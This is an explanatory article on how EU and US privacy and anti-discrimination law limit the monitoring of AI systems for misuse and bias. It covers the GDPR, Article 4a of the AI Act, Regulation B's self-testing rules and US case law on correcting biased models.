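# Conflicts between AI safety monitoring and privacy or anti-discrimination law

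## What safety monitoring collects and which laws limit it

Safety monitoring of an AI system means collecting and examining data about its use or effects to find bias, misuse or malfunction. Most of this data concerns people. It may show who applied for a loan and who got one, what someone typed to a chatbot, or which faces a recognition system confused. Privacy law limits how organisations collect, read, keep and share such data. Anti-discrimination law limits both asking people about traits such as race or sex and acting on the answers. A company that checks its AI system for harm to people can therefore break laws meant to protect the same people. Legislators, courts and companies have found partial solutions, which differ considerably between the European Union and the United States.

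A US company that uses a scoring model to make car loans must not discriminate by race, but federal credit rules generally prohibit it from asking applicants their race. The rules for mortgages are different. The car lender must therefore treat groups fairly without a record of who belongs to which group.

When a chatbot user is planning an attack and asking the chatbot for help, the only evidence is in the text of the chats. To find that user, the company's software or staff must go through everyone else's conversations too, including the ones about illnesses, divorces and debts.

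When a European employer uses an AI system to sort job applications, the EU's AI Act requires it to keep logs, which are automatic records of events in the system's operation. The employer must also delete personal data once it no longer needs them, under EU data protection law. In *EU Digital Laws* (2026), the privacy professionals' association IAPP warns that such logs may capture personal data and make it harder for people to see, correct or erase what an organisation holds about them.

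### Five questions about any monitor

Here, "monitor" means anything that does the checking, whether a statistical test, software, or a team of reviewers. Asking five questions about a monitor reveals most of its legal problems.

1. What data does it collect? A daily count of refused requests is a long way from the full text of every chat.
2. About whom?
3. How long does the organisation keep the data?
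4. Who sees it: only software, a few trained reviewers, or any engineer with a password?
5. To whom does the organisation pass it? Auditors, regulators, other companies and the police are all possible answers.

Safety monitoring of a chatbot can collect information about the people its users write about, as well as the users themselves. The users have at least clicked through some terms of service, but a former partner, patient or employee they mention has agreed to nothing and probably does not know the conversation exists.

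### The European rules

In Europe the main limit is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. "Processing" means almost anything done with that data, including storing or viewing it. Most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

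Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Consent suits misuse monitoring badly because people can withdraw it at any time, and the users who most need monitoring would be the first to do so. A legal obligation counts only if EU law or a member state's law imposes it, so an American statute does not qualify. Most private companies rely on legitimate interests. They must show that the processing is necessary for a real interest, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned, especially children, do not outweigh it.

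Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, a controller must specify its purpose when it collects data and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. Suppose a company collected chats to answer users' questions and a year later wants to search them for fraud. Unless the users consent or a law authorises the search, the company must assess whether the two purposes are compatible. It must consider the link between them, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes that can be reversed only with separately held information). A company that announces misuse monitoring from the start avoids most of this assessment.

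Data minimisation limits an organisation to the personal data that its stated purpose requires. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, interprets this to mean that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. This rule is hard to apply when monitoring for rare events. If one chat in a million describes an attack, the other 999,999 are irrelevant, but the organisation cannot tell which ones they are without scanning them. The argument that scanning every chat is necessary is fairly good for a quick automated pass, but much weaker for keeping the full text of every chat afterwards.

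Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a controller may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, though longer periods are allowed for public archives, research and statistics under safeguards. The principle sets no fixed period, so each controller must choose one and be able to justify it. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but it does apply to pseudonymised data, because someone with the key can still identify the people concerned.

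Special category data get stricter treatment. By default, Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data that identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. The two that matter most for monitoring are the person's explicit consent and a "substantial public interest" based on EU or national law. A company's own judgment that its bias test is important does not satisfy the public interest exception.

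This list only partly overlaps with the protected traits of anti-discrimination law, the characteristics that certain decisions must not be based on. Sex and age, for example, are protected traits but are not in Article 9. A European employer can therefore test its hiring software for bias against women under the ordinary rules, but it needs one of the exceptions to test for bias against an ethnic minority. A company that monitors chats only to find fraudsters will also collect health data, even if it doesn't want to. Article 10 separately restricts data about criminal convictions and offences, so a company should consider it before building a list of users it suspects of crimes.

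Some of these rules may change, because in October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the position includes a new article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the member states rejected the European Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have exempted many pseudonymised records from the rules. The amendments are not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027.

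### The American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of data, including health records, financial data, credit reports, student records and data about young children. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) calls this approach "sectoral". The federal laws generally leave states free to add their own requirements. For chatbots, the most important federal law is probably the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which limits intercepting people's messages and disclosing stored ones. The Federal Trade Commission covers some of what these laws leave out, because it can act broadly against unfair or deceptive practices, including a company's failure to keep its own privacy promises.

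A European company needs a legal ground to process personal data, whereas an American company can process it unless a statute prevents it, and for much ordinary data no federal statute does.

Nearly two dozen states have their own privacy laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Maryland's comes close to European data minimisation, and the advocacy group EPIC wants Congress to copy it. EPIC explains in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* that Maryland lets a business collect what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a product or service the consumer requested. Collecting sensitive data must be "strictly necessary". Because consumers don't request misuse monitoring, a company would have to argue that it is part of maintaining the service or that it falls under one of the statute's exceptions. H.R. 8413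 would replace the state laws with a single national standard. After a House hearing in June, IANS (2026) reported in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* that Democrats and privacy advocates object that the bill would weaken the stronger state laws.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US anti-discrimination law recognises two kinds of wrong. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule or system burdens one protected group more than another. (European law has a similar pair, direct and indirect discrimination.)

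Suppose an employer's AI system screens 200 job applications, 100 from men and 100 from women. If the system takes points off because an applicant is a woman, that is disparate treatment. If it instead has no information about sex but rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history, it might pass 60 men and only 36 women, because more of the women took time off to raise children. This is disparate impact, because the same rule applies to everyone but burdens women more. Disparate impact is not automatically illegal. Under US employment law, the employer can defend the rule by showing that the job requires it, and the applicants can reply that another rule would have served the employer as well and hurt fewer women.

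The employer can discover the gap between the 60 and the 36 only if it knows each applicant's sex. Otherwise it sees 96 successful applications out of 200, with no sign of a gap. If it finds the gap and closes it by setting a lower bar for women, it is selecting applicants by sex, which is disparate treatment. Dropping the career-gap rule for everyone would have been safer. Employers therefore have good reason to record the trait, but also to be nervous about keeping it on file, because a rejected applicant's lawyer may later ask how they used it.

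### The EU AI Act

Europe also has an AI-specific law, the AI Act of 2024, which sorts systems into four levels of risk, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* explains. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, including those for recruitment and loans, must meet strict requirements on testing, transparency and human supervision, though some of these duties have yet to start applying. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to disclose the use of AI, and the Act leaves minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, alone. The general-purpose models that power chatbots fall outside these levels and have separate duties, which are heavier for models that pose "systemic" risks. The Act does not replace the GDPR. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, provides that EU law on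 data protection, privacy and confidential communications applies to personal data processed under the Act. It allows narrow exceptions, including Article 4a, which lets companies use special category data to look for bias.

### What law does to a monitor

People who complain that privacy law "prevents" some safety measure can mean at least four different things.

The law may forbid some monitoring. For example, a European chatbot company that inferred its users' religion to monitor some of them more closely would find it very hard to qualify for an exception under Article 9. In other cases, the law may allow monitoring under certain conditions, as Article 4a does for bias tests.

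Sometimes the law permits monitoring but makes it more expensive. A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and certain users of high-risk AI systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. Logs full of personal data need security, access controls and someone to answer people who ask for a copy of their data. A large company can absorb the expense, but a small one may decide to monitor less.

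Legal uncertainty also deters monitoring. The legitimate interests test requires weighing interests case by case, and Winau (2023), in *Areas of Tension in the Application of AI and Data Protection Law*, argues that this allows a proportionate result in each case but creates legal uncertainty. Winau notes that the British government, faced with the same complaint, proposed a new legal basis with no balancing test. Such uncertainty can last a long time, because if a company's lawyers advise against a monitor that a court would have allowed, no case arises to settle the question.

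The remedies differ too. Only a legislature can lift a prohibition, a regulator can resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing guidance, and better tools reduce costs.

True contradictions between two laws, where no conduct would satisfy both, are less common than one might expect. The employer with the logs faces a tension that careful design can ease. It can probably comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR by recording only the fields it needs, replacing names with codes, keeping the records for as long as the AI Act requires and then deleting them. Where EU law requires a record, that requirement is a legal basis under the GDPR for keeping it. A foreign court's order to preserve chats that must be deleted under European law comes closer to a real contradiction, because a foreign order does not count as a legal obligation under Article 6 of the GDPR.

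The car lender can obey both of its rules at once if it never asks about race and happens to lend fairly. But without asking, it has no direct way to check whether its lending is fair, so even compatible laws can hinder monitoring.

EU legislators have mostly left companies to reconcile the rules themselves. A recital to the 2026 amendments lists abuse detection among the safeguards against AI-made sexual images of real people, and suggests that providers could follow up and report misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law", but leaves them to work out how. When the AI Act was still a draft, Winau argued that applying it alongside data protection law was not enough and that legislators should decide the balance themselves.

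Some limits on monitoring come from contracts rather than legislation. Many business customers want zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after answering. A provider that signs one can no longer search last month's conversations for an attack. It accepted that limit to win the customer, and it could renegotiate, charge more or refuse. Such a commercial choice can also become a legal limit, because an American company that breaks a privacy promise to its users may be engaging in a deceptive practice. When a company says that it cannot monitor something, it is worth asking whether a statute or a sales contract prevents it.

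## Using sensitive data to find bias under European law

Until July 2026, the GDPR usually prevented European companies from testing AI systems for ethnic bias, because it bans the processing of special category data, including ethnic origin, by default. The EU has since added an exception for bias tests, Article 4a of the AI Act, but its conditions are strict enough to rule out some useful monitoring.

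### Why Article 9 blocked bias tests

Suppose a software company wants to know whether a tool it sells for scoring job applications makes more mistakes about some ethnic groups than others. It runs the tool on the applications of 1,000 past applicants whom experienced recruiters considered qualified, and the tool rejects 130 of them, an error rate of 13 percent. If the company knows that 800 of these applicants belong to the ethnic majority and 200 to a minority, it may find that the tool rejected 80 of the 800 and 50 of the 200. The error rate is then 10 percent for the majority and 25 percent for the minority. The company cannot calculate these separate rates without knowing each applicant's ethnicity.

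*De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) points out that organisations often don't know their applicants' ethnicity. A tool that leaves out ethnicity can still discriminate, because other facts can stand in for it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) gives an example adapted from a real Dutch case. A government agency uses students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' house to look for those who falsely claim to live away from home. All three factors look neutral, but the agency needs the students' ethnicity to check whether these factors single out certain ethnic groups. Public statistics by postcode would probably mislead it, since they describe the general population rather than students with grants. The auditors in the real case had no sensitive data, so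 they tested for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect, which can give a first impression at best.

Explicit consent looks like the most promising exception in Article 9, but under the GDPR consent is valid only if people give it freely. A mortgage applicant's consent would generally be invalid, according to an IAPP article, because the applicant may feel that refusing would hurt the application. A job applicant is in the same position. Even when consent is valid, relying on it can make the bias test unreliable, because many people may refuse and those who agree may differ from the rest.

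Most other exceptions that might fit depend on an EU or national law authorising the processing. In early 2025 van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that did so for correcting bias in AI systems. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) likewise concludes that recruiters should rarely be able to meet the exceptions. It also describes a reading of Article 9 as an anti-discrimination rule in itself, since an employer that never learns an applicant's religion cannot hold it against them. This works well against a prejudiced recruiter but badly against software that infers religion from a postcode without anyone at the company noticing.

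Tests for bias by sex or age avoid this problem, since neither is special category data. But if the company wants to know whether the tool treats older women from an ethnic minority worse than other older women, it needs data on ethnicity, and Article 9 applies again.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act of 2024 allowed some use of sensitive data to test for bias, and so supplied the EU law that the GDPR's "substantial public interest" exception requires. Only providers of high-risk systems could rely on it, so an employer that rented a hiring tool could not. On van Bekkum's reading, it covered only the datasets used to train, validate and test those systems, so nobody could use it to monitor a system for bias once it was in service. Van Bekkum thinks legislators left out continuous monitoring deliberately, to stop companies from processing sensitive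 data throughout a system's life.

In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the Dutch dating app Breeze was allowed, and required, to adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. But Article 10(5) of the AI Act would not have let Breeze use its members' ethnicity to do this, because the article covers only high-risk systems and dating apps are not classed as high-risk.

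In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader exception, and legislators adopted a tightened version in the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It deleted the original exception, Article 10(5), six days before the exception was due to apply.

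Article 4a has no start date of its own. It is in the AI Act's opening chapters, most of which have applied since February 2025, so it appears to have applied from 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also treated the amendments as in force that week. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, instead suggests the date on which the AI Act itself began to apply, generally 2 August 2026, but the difference hardly matters now.

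Moving the exception out of Article 10 mattered more, because the same regulation postponed the rest of that article, along with most other duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 or August 2028. If the exception had stayed in Article 10, companies would have had to wait for it too.

### A hiring tool under the six conditions

The company with the hiring tool is the provider of a high-risk system, so Article 4a(1) applies to it. The company may process special category data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum interprets this phrase using the EU Court of Justice's case law, which requires a precise goal and the least intrusive measure that achieves it. "Comparing how often the tool rejects qualified applicants from different ethnic groups" is a much better goal than "checking for fairness", which is too vague.

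The company should also use data on no more people than it needs to measure the gap reliably. With a tenth of the applicants, the same error rates would mean 5 rejections out of 20 in one group and 8 out of 80 in the other, and a gap based on so few people could well be chance.

Article 4a lets the company hold applicants' answers about their ethnicity, but it doesn't require anyone to answer. The company must decide whether to let people state their own ethnicity or to classify them by fixed criteria. Van Bekkum found no established best practice, and the Court of Justice has held that no single criterion determines ethnic origin.

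Condition (a) is that the company could not detect and correct bias effectively using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The company could invent pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and compare the scores. This would show whether the tool reacts to names, but not whether it marks down foreign degrees. Generating more realistic synthetic applicants requires a sample of real sensitive data, as van Bekkum notes. The company can therefore probably satisfy condition (a), though it would be wise to run the name test first and keep the results.

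Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-using the data, as well as state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation. To calculate error rates, the company needs only four columns: a code for each applicant, the recruiters' judgment, the tool's decision and the applicant's ethnicity. It can store the key to the codes separately, leave out the CVs and block anyone from copying the ethnicity column into its other databases.

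To meet condition (c), the company must control and document access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality see the data. It might name two analysts and automatically record each time they open the table.

Under condition (d), no other party may receive or access the data, so the company can't share the table with the employers that use its tool. An employer that has collected its applicants' ethnicity data under Article 4a can't send it to the company either. The company therefore has to ask applicants itself or find another lawful source.

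Condition (e) requires the company to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Suppose the company sets a six-month retention period and discovers that the tool marks down degrees from outside the EU. It removes that rule for everyone and repeats the test. If the error rates are now 10 and 11 percent, it must delete the ethnicity data. If its engineers are still looking for the cause after six months, it must delete the data anyway. If the test finds no bias to correct, the GDPR's storage limitation principle still prevents the company from keeping the data just in case.

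Finally, condition (f) requires the company to explain in its GDPR records why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked. The results of the name test belong in that explanation.

A company that satisfies Article 9 still needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible, because Article 10 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for bias. For hiring tools, that duty now starts in December 2027. Until then, a private company probably has to rely on legitimate interests, which gives applicants a right to object. If many object, the sample becomes unrepresentative again.

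### Deployers and other systems

Article 4a(2) extends the permission, with all six conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The possible bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The legislators give the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences. Breeze could probably now use members' ethnicity to correct its algorithm if enough of them were willing to state it.

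An employer can also test a rented hiring tool on its own applicants. Van Bekkum had criticised the old rule on this point, using the example of a Dutch employer that rents a system from a Greek provider. The provider cannot properly remove discriminatory effects without knowing where and on whom the employer uses the system.

Under the new wording, paragraph 1 still ties providers of high-risk systems to the dataset examination in Article 10, but paragraph 2 has no such link. If van Bekkum's reading of the old text still applies, the odd result is that an employer may test the tool's live decisions for ethnic bias, while the company that built the tool may examine only its development data.

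Paragraph 2 also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so an employer doesn't breach Article 4a by never testing its rented tool. If it does test, it must pay to meet six conditions and may produce evidence against itself. Employers that already worry about discrimination claims may use the exception, but it gives others little reason to start testing.

### Outside auditors and returning bias

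Condition (d), which bans other parties from accessing the data, makes independent audits harder. Auditors who see only a company's summary have to trust that the company assigned people to the right groups and left nobody out, which is much of what they would want to check.

Article 4a does not define "other parties". The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes contractors that process data on the controller's behalf, so a company could argue that an auditor working as such a contractor is not an "other party" either. But the legislators chose a different phrase, and they also ruled out data being "otherwise accessed", which is broad. Such an auditor would also be handling the data on the instructions of the company under audit, so most people would not consider the auditor independent.

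A safer arrangement is for the auditor to write the test, the company's analysts to run it, and the auditor to receive only the error rates. This works for a group of 200 applicants, but for a group of three the error rate may reveal what happened to a particular person, so the company would have to withhold it. Van Bekkum thinks a provider can probably still receive anonymised data from a body that collected it lawfully, such as a national statistics office. Some methods also allow error rates to be calculated without anyone seeing the individual records.

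The deletion rule in condition (e) works best if a bias stays corrected. But a hiring tool can become biased again after a software update, or when an employer starts recruiting in another city. It can also learn from its own past outputs, and Article 4a(2) mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs.

The company may keep the error rates, as long as they don't identify anyone, but it needs new sensitive data for the next test. Collecting the data once a year, running the test and then deleting the data appears to be lawful. Continuous monitoring is much harder to justify, so if the company tests each January, a bias that returns in February may go unnoticed until the following January. Deletion also removes individual records that a rejected applicant might later have used to prove discrimination.

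### The dispute over the exception

Supporters of an exception argue that organisations struggle to find discrimination if they are not allowed to use the data that would reveal it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, largely accepted this argument. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supports the wider exception in principle. It acknowledges that processing sensitive data creates risks, but notes that undetected bias may pose a wider risk to the people whose data the system later processes, and even to society as a whole.

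They objected, though, that the Commission's draft had lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and they wanted the old standard back. They also asked for examples of systems outside the high-risk category that would justify the exception, and asked whether "may" implied a duty to test. The legislators restored strict necessity, added the example about permits and stated that paragraph 2 creates no duty.

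The final text only partly follows the authorities on one point. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the exception to biases with "sufficiently serious" effects. The text instead requires a likely "negative impact on fundamental rights", which a company could claim for almost any bias against a protected group.

In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, approves of the result. It argues that the strict necessity requirement keeps the exception narrow. It also argues that the old limit to high-risk systems penalised smaller developers, which often serve particular languages or cultures and need to check for bias to compete with larger rivals. (Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.) The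 argument about small developers is only partly convincing, because CERRE itself finds that the GDPR's largely fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. The six conditions add more such costs, so a three-person company may be unable to afford a bias test that it is now allowed to run.

Civil society groups mostly opposed the change. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, argues that the extension goes against data minimisation and that sensitive data is only one of many tools against algorithmic discrimination. Condition (a) already obliges a company to use other tools, such as the test with invented names, wherever they are effective. ECNL also considers the existing measures for high-risk systems appropriate, but those measures would have left Breeze without a solution.

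Another objection is that companies will abuse the exception. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026) warned, when the text was still a proposal, that companies could collect data on religion or sexual preference on the pretext of looking for bias, and that the data could then be used to target people. The final text prohibits such re-use, and regulators can check the records required by condition (f). But companies don't have to share those records unless a regulator asks for them, so the protection depends heavily on how often regulators ask.

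*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a detailed critique by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, including ECNL and AlgorithmWatch, argues that pseudonymisation is weak protection for detailed records because advanced AI tools can easily work out who the people are. This is a serious problem for a table full of CVs, but less so for a table with four columns. However, the company may need the CVs again to find the cause of a bias, and removing names from them will do little to hide people's identities. Condition (b) requires state-of-the-art measures and lists pseudonymisation as one of several, so a company that relied on pseudonymisation alone would probably fall short.

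EDRi also sees a gap in oversight, since systems outside the high-risk category escape most of the AI Act's requirements. According to the joint opinion, data protection authorities are the main supervisors of processing under Article 4a, and their GDPR powers do not depend on the AI Act's risk levels, which partly addresses EDRi's concern. But they have no list of the companies that use the exception, so they would often have to rely on complaints to learn of misuse.

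The hardest objection to test is that sensitive data will become a normal part of AI development. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that bias detection, though important, should not have this effect. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* makes a similar complaint about the re-use of workers' data. Both link Article 4a to a separate proposal to amend the GDPR's rules on sensitive data that end up in AI datasets incidentally. The counterargument is that Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data for only one purpose and requires deletion afterwards. Outsiders will find it difficult to check whether companies comply, since companies need not publish how often they use the exception or how many people's data they hold.

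A more technical objection is that the tests may not achieve enough to justify the intrusion. IAPP lists, among the arguments against an exception, that methods for building non-discriminatory AI are still immature, so a company may collect people's ethnicity and still fail to fix its system. A test can still be worth running, because a company that finds a bias it cannot remove can withdraw the tool. But as van Bekkum points out, immature methods make strict necessity harder to prove, because measuring a bias is much more exact than preventing discrimination.

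### France and the United Kingdom

National law can still restrict the use of sensitive data to find bias. In 2007 France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not rest on ethnic origin or race, because the Constitution guarantees equality without distinction of origin, race or religion. French criminal law also sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for storing data on ethnic origin without express consent, except where the law permits it.

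French researchers often use the birthplace and nationality of people and their parents as proxies for race or ethnicity. A hiring-tool test that relied on these proxies would catch some bias against immigrants and their children but miss bias against black applicants from Martinique or Guadeloupe, whose families have been French for generations.

As part of an EU regulation, Article 4a applies directly in France and takes priority over conflicting French statutes. It is less certain how a French court would reconcile it with the Constitutional Council's ruling, so a cautious French company will probably keep using birthplace data.

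The United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, has a more permissive rule that is not specific to AI. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation where they need it to check or monitor whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. They may not rely on this rule to make decisions about a particular person, or where the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. They must also have a written policy for the data, and must stop using a person's data if that person tells them to in writing.

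The British condition does not ban access by other parties or require data to be deleted as soon as a bias is fixed, although the general rules on security, sharing and retention still apply. Its phrase "keep under review" also suits repeated testing much better than the EU's "detection and correction". A British company with the same hiring tool could bring in an outside auditor under a suitable contract and keep its applicants' ethnicity data for as long as it could show that it needed it to check whether the gap had returned.

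## Collecting race and sex data for bias tests under United States law

When an American car lender wants to test its scoring model for racial bias, the main obstacle is an anti-discrimination rule, not a privacy law.

### What lenders may and must ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by traits including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, implements the Act through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor generally may not ask about anyone's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction. Like Article 9 of the GDPR, the ban is better at preventing bias by a prejudiced loan officer than by a model with several hundred variables, some of which correlate closely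 with race. The ban does not cover age, so the car lender can ask for dates of birth and test for age bias.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, by contrast, requires lenders to request ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age from people applying for a mortgage to buy or refinance their main home. Applicants may refuse, but the lender must then record their ethnicity, race and sex as well as it can from their appearance or surname. An application by video counts as one made in person, but a lender that receives an online form without video does not have to follow up on missing answers.

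A bank may therefore know the race of most of its mortgage applicants and of none of its car loan applicants. Outsiders can also study mortgage applications by race, because many lenders must report their data to the government, which publishes a version of it. Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of the news site The Markup analysed more than two million of these records in *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) and found that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. The industry fairly objected that the public records leave out credit scores, which might explain part of the gap. Nobody outside the lenders could have started a similar study of car loans.

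Small-business credit is slowly moving towards the mortgage model. In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to collect data on these loans, and the CFPB's revised rule gives them until 1 January 2028 to comply.

### The self-test and its privilege

The car lender can ask applicants their race and sex as part of a self-test, a voluntary study of whether it complies with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003), issued when the Federal Reserve still wrote Regulation B, made an exception for self-tests but otherwise kept the ban on asking for credit other than mortgages. The lender must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is asking to monitor its own compliance, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate on the basis of their answer or refusal to answer. If it plans to infer missing answers from appearance or surname, it must tell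 them that too.

Lenders worry that the results of their bias tests will end up in court. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) therefore implemented a legal privilege that Congress had created for self-tests. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, neither government agencies nor applicants may obtain a privileged report to prove a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender can share the report with an outside auditor or consultant without losing the privilege. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act is more restrictive about sharing the underlying data.

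However, the privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as a survey of applicants or an experiment in which testers pose as borrowers. It does not cover a statistical analysis of existing loan files. If the lender surveys its applicants about race and compares their answers with the model's decisions, it has a good argument that the comparison is privileged, because the lender could not have made it from the files alone. If the lender instead estimates race from the surnames and addresses in its files, the analysis is probably not privileged.

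A lender that finds a likely violation must also take corrective action, which can include offering credit to people it wrongly rejected and compensating them. A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily publishes the results, gives them to a regulator or uses them to defend itself, even if the results are favorable. The privilege does not apply in a suit brought only under a state's fair lending law, although the lender can ask the court to limit who sees the results.

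Regulation B thus permits the lender to check its model, but on terms that discourage it from telling anyone what it found.

### Measuring a gap

Suppose the car lender surveys 2,000 recent applicants, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black, and finds that its model approved 700 of the white applicants and 500 of the Black ones.

Calculating those figures is not disparate treatment, since the lender has not made any decision because of an applicant's race. The lender also would not commit disparate treatment merely by learning of the gap and leaving the model unchanged. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intent to discriminate means choosing a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely despite it.

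### Changing the model after seeing the gap

The leading case on correction concerns a 2003 exam that the city of New Haven gave to firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 32 percent of Black and 20 percent of Hispanic candidates. The ten people eligible for the eight open lieutenant posts were all white. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, sued.

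In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the city, holding that it had acted because of race and that fear of a lawsuit did not excuse this. The city would have needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate impact case. A statistical gap was not enough, because an employer can defend a test that is related to the job. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity.

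A scoring model doesn't fit this distinction neatly, since its owner can redesign it after every batch of applicants. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues read *Ricci* as a reason to build fairness in before deployment, because revising a model after its results are known might be disparate treatment. Pauline Kim, a law professor, replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that this reads too much into the case. She argued that New Haven harmed identifiable people by discarding the results of an exam they had studied for and passed, while a company that audits its model and changes it for future applicants takes nothing from anyone in particular. She added that the law has long encouraged voluntary efforts to comply.

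Kim has the better reading of *Ricci*, at least where the change is neutral. Suppose the lender discovers that its model deducts points for having moved house in the past two years, a factor that predicts repayment poorly and accounts for most of the gap. It can drop that variable for everyone who applies from next month. If it also rescored last month's applicants and withdrew approvals, it would be acting much more like New Haven. An employer that continuously monitors a hiring tool should likewise be wary of correcting it during a hiring round.

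White applicants might object that the lender dropped the variable to help Black applicants. Courts have so far mostly tolerated neutral rules adopted for such reasons. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a selective school's new admissions policy that ignored race, though the board had adopted it partly to diversify the school. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, so the question remains open nationally.

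### Using race inside the model

Regulation B forbids lenders to consider race when they evaluate creditworthiness, so the car lender can't close its gap by setting a lower cutoff for Black applicants. Employers face a more explicit ban under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment discrimination statute, which Congress amended in 1991 to prohibit adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex.

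Many technical methods for reducing bias fall between dropping a variable and setting separate cutoffs. Engineers can include applicants' race in the training data, penalise the model for unequal approval rates between races, and then remove race before the model scores anyone. Two applicants with the same file get the same score, whatever their race. But race still influenced the model's weights during training, and some people will be denied loans they would have got under the unconstrained model.

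Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), treats such a constraint as disparate treatment that needs a defence. He thought one was available because the Supreme Court had allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans by employers. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), were less optimistic. They argued that, under the Court's decisions on university admissions, a fixed numerical adjustment for race was the kind of affirmative action most likely to fail, and that an algorithm can hardly make any other kind. They thought the cases on government contracting offered a stronger legal basis. Those cases allow numerical remedies only for discrimination that the organisation itself played a part in, so it would have to show how much of the gap it had caused.

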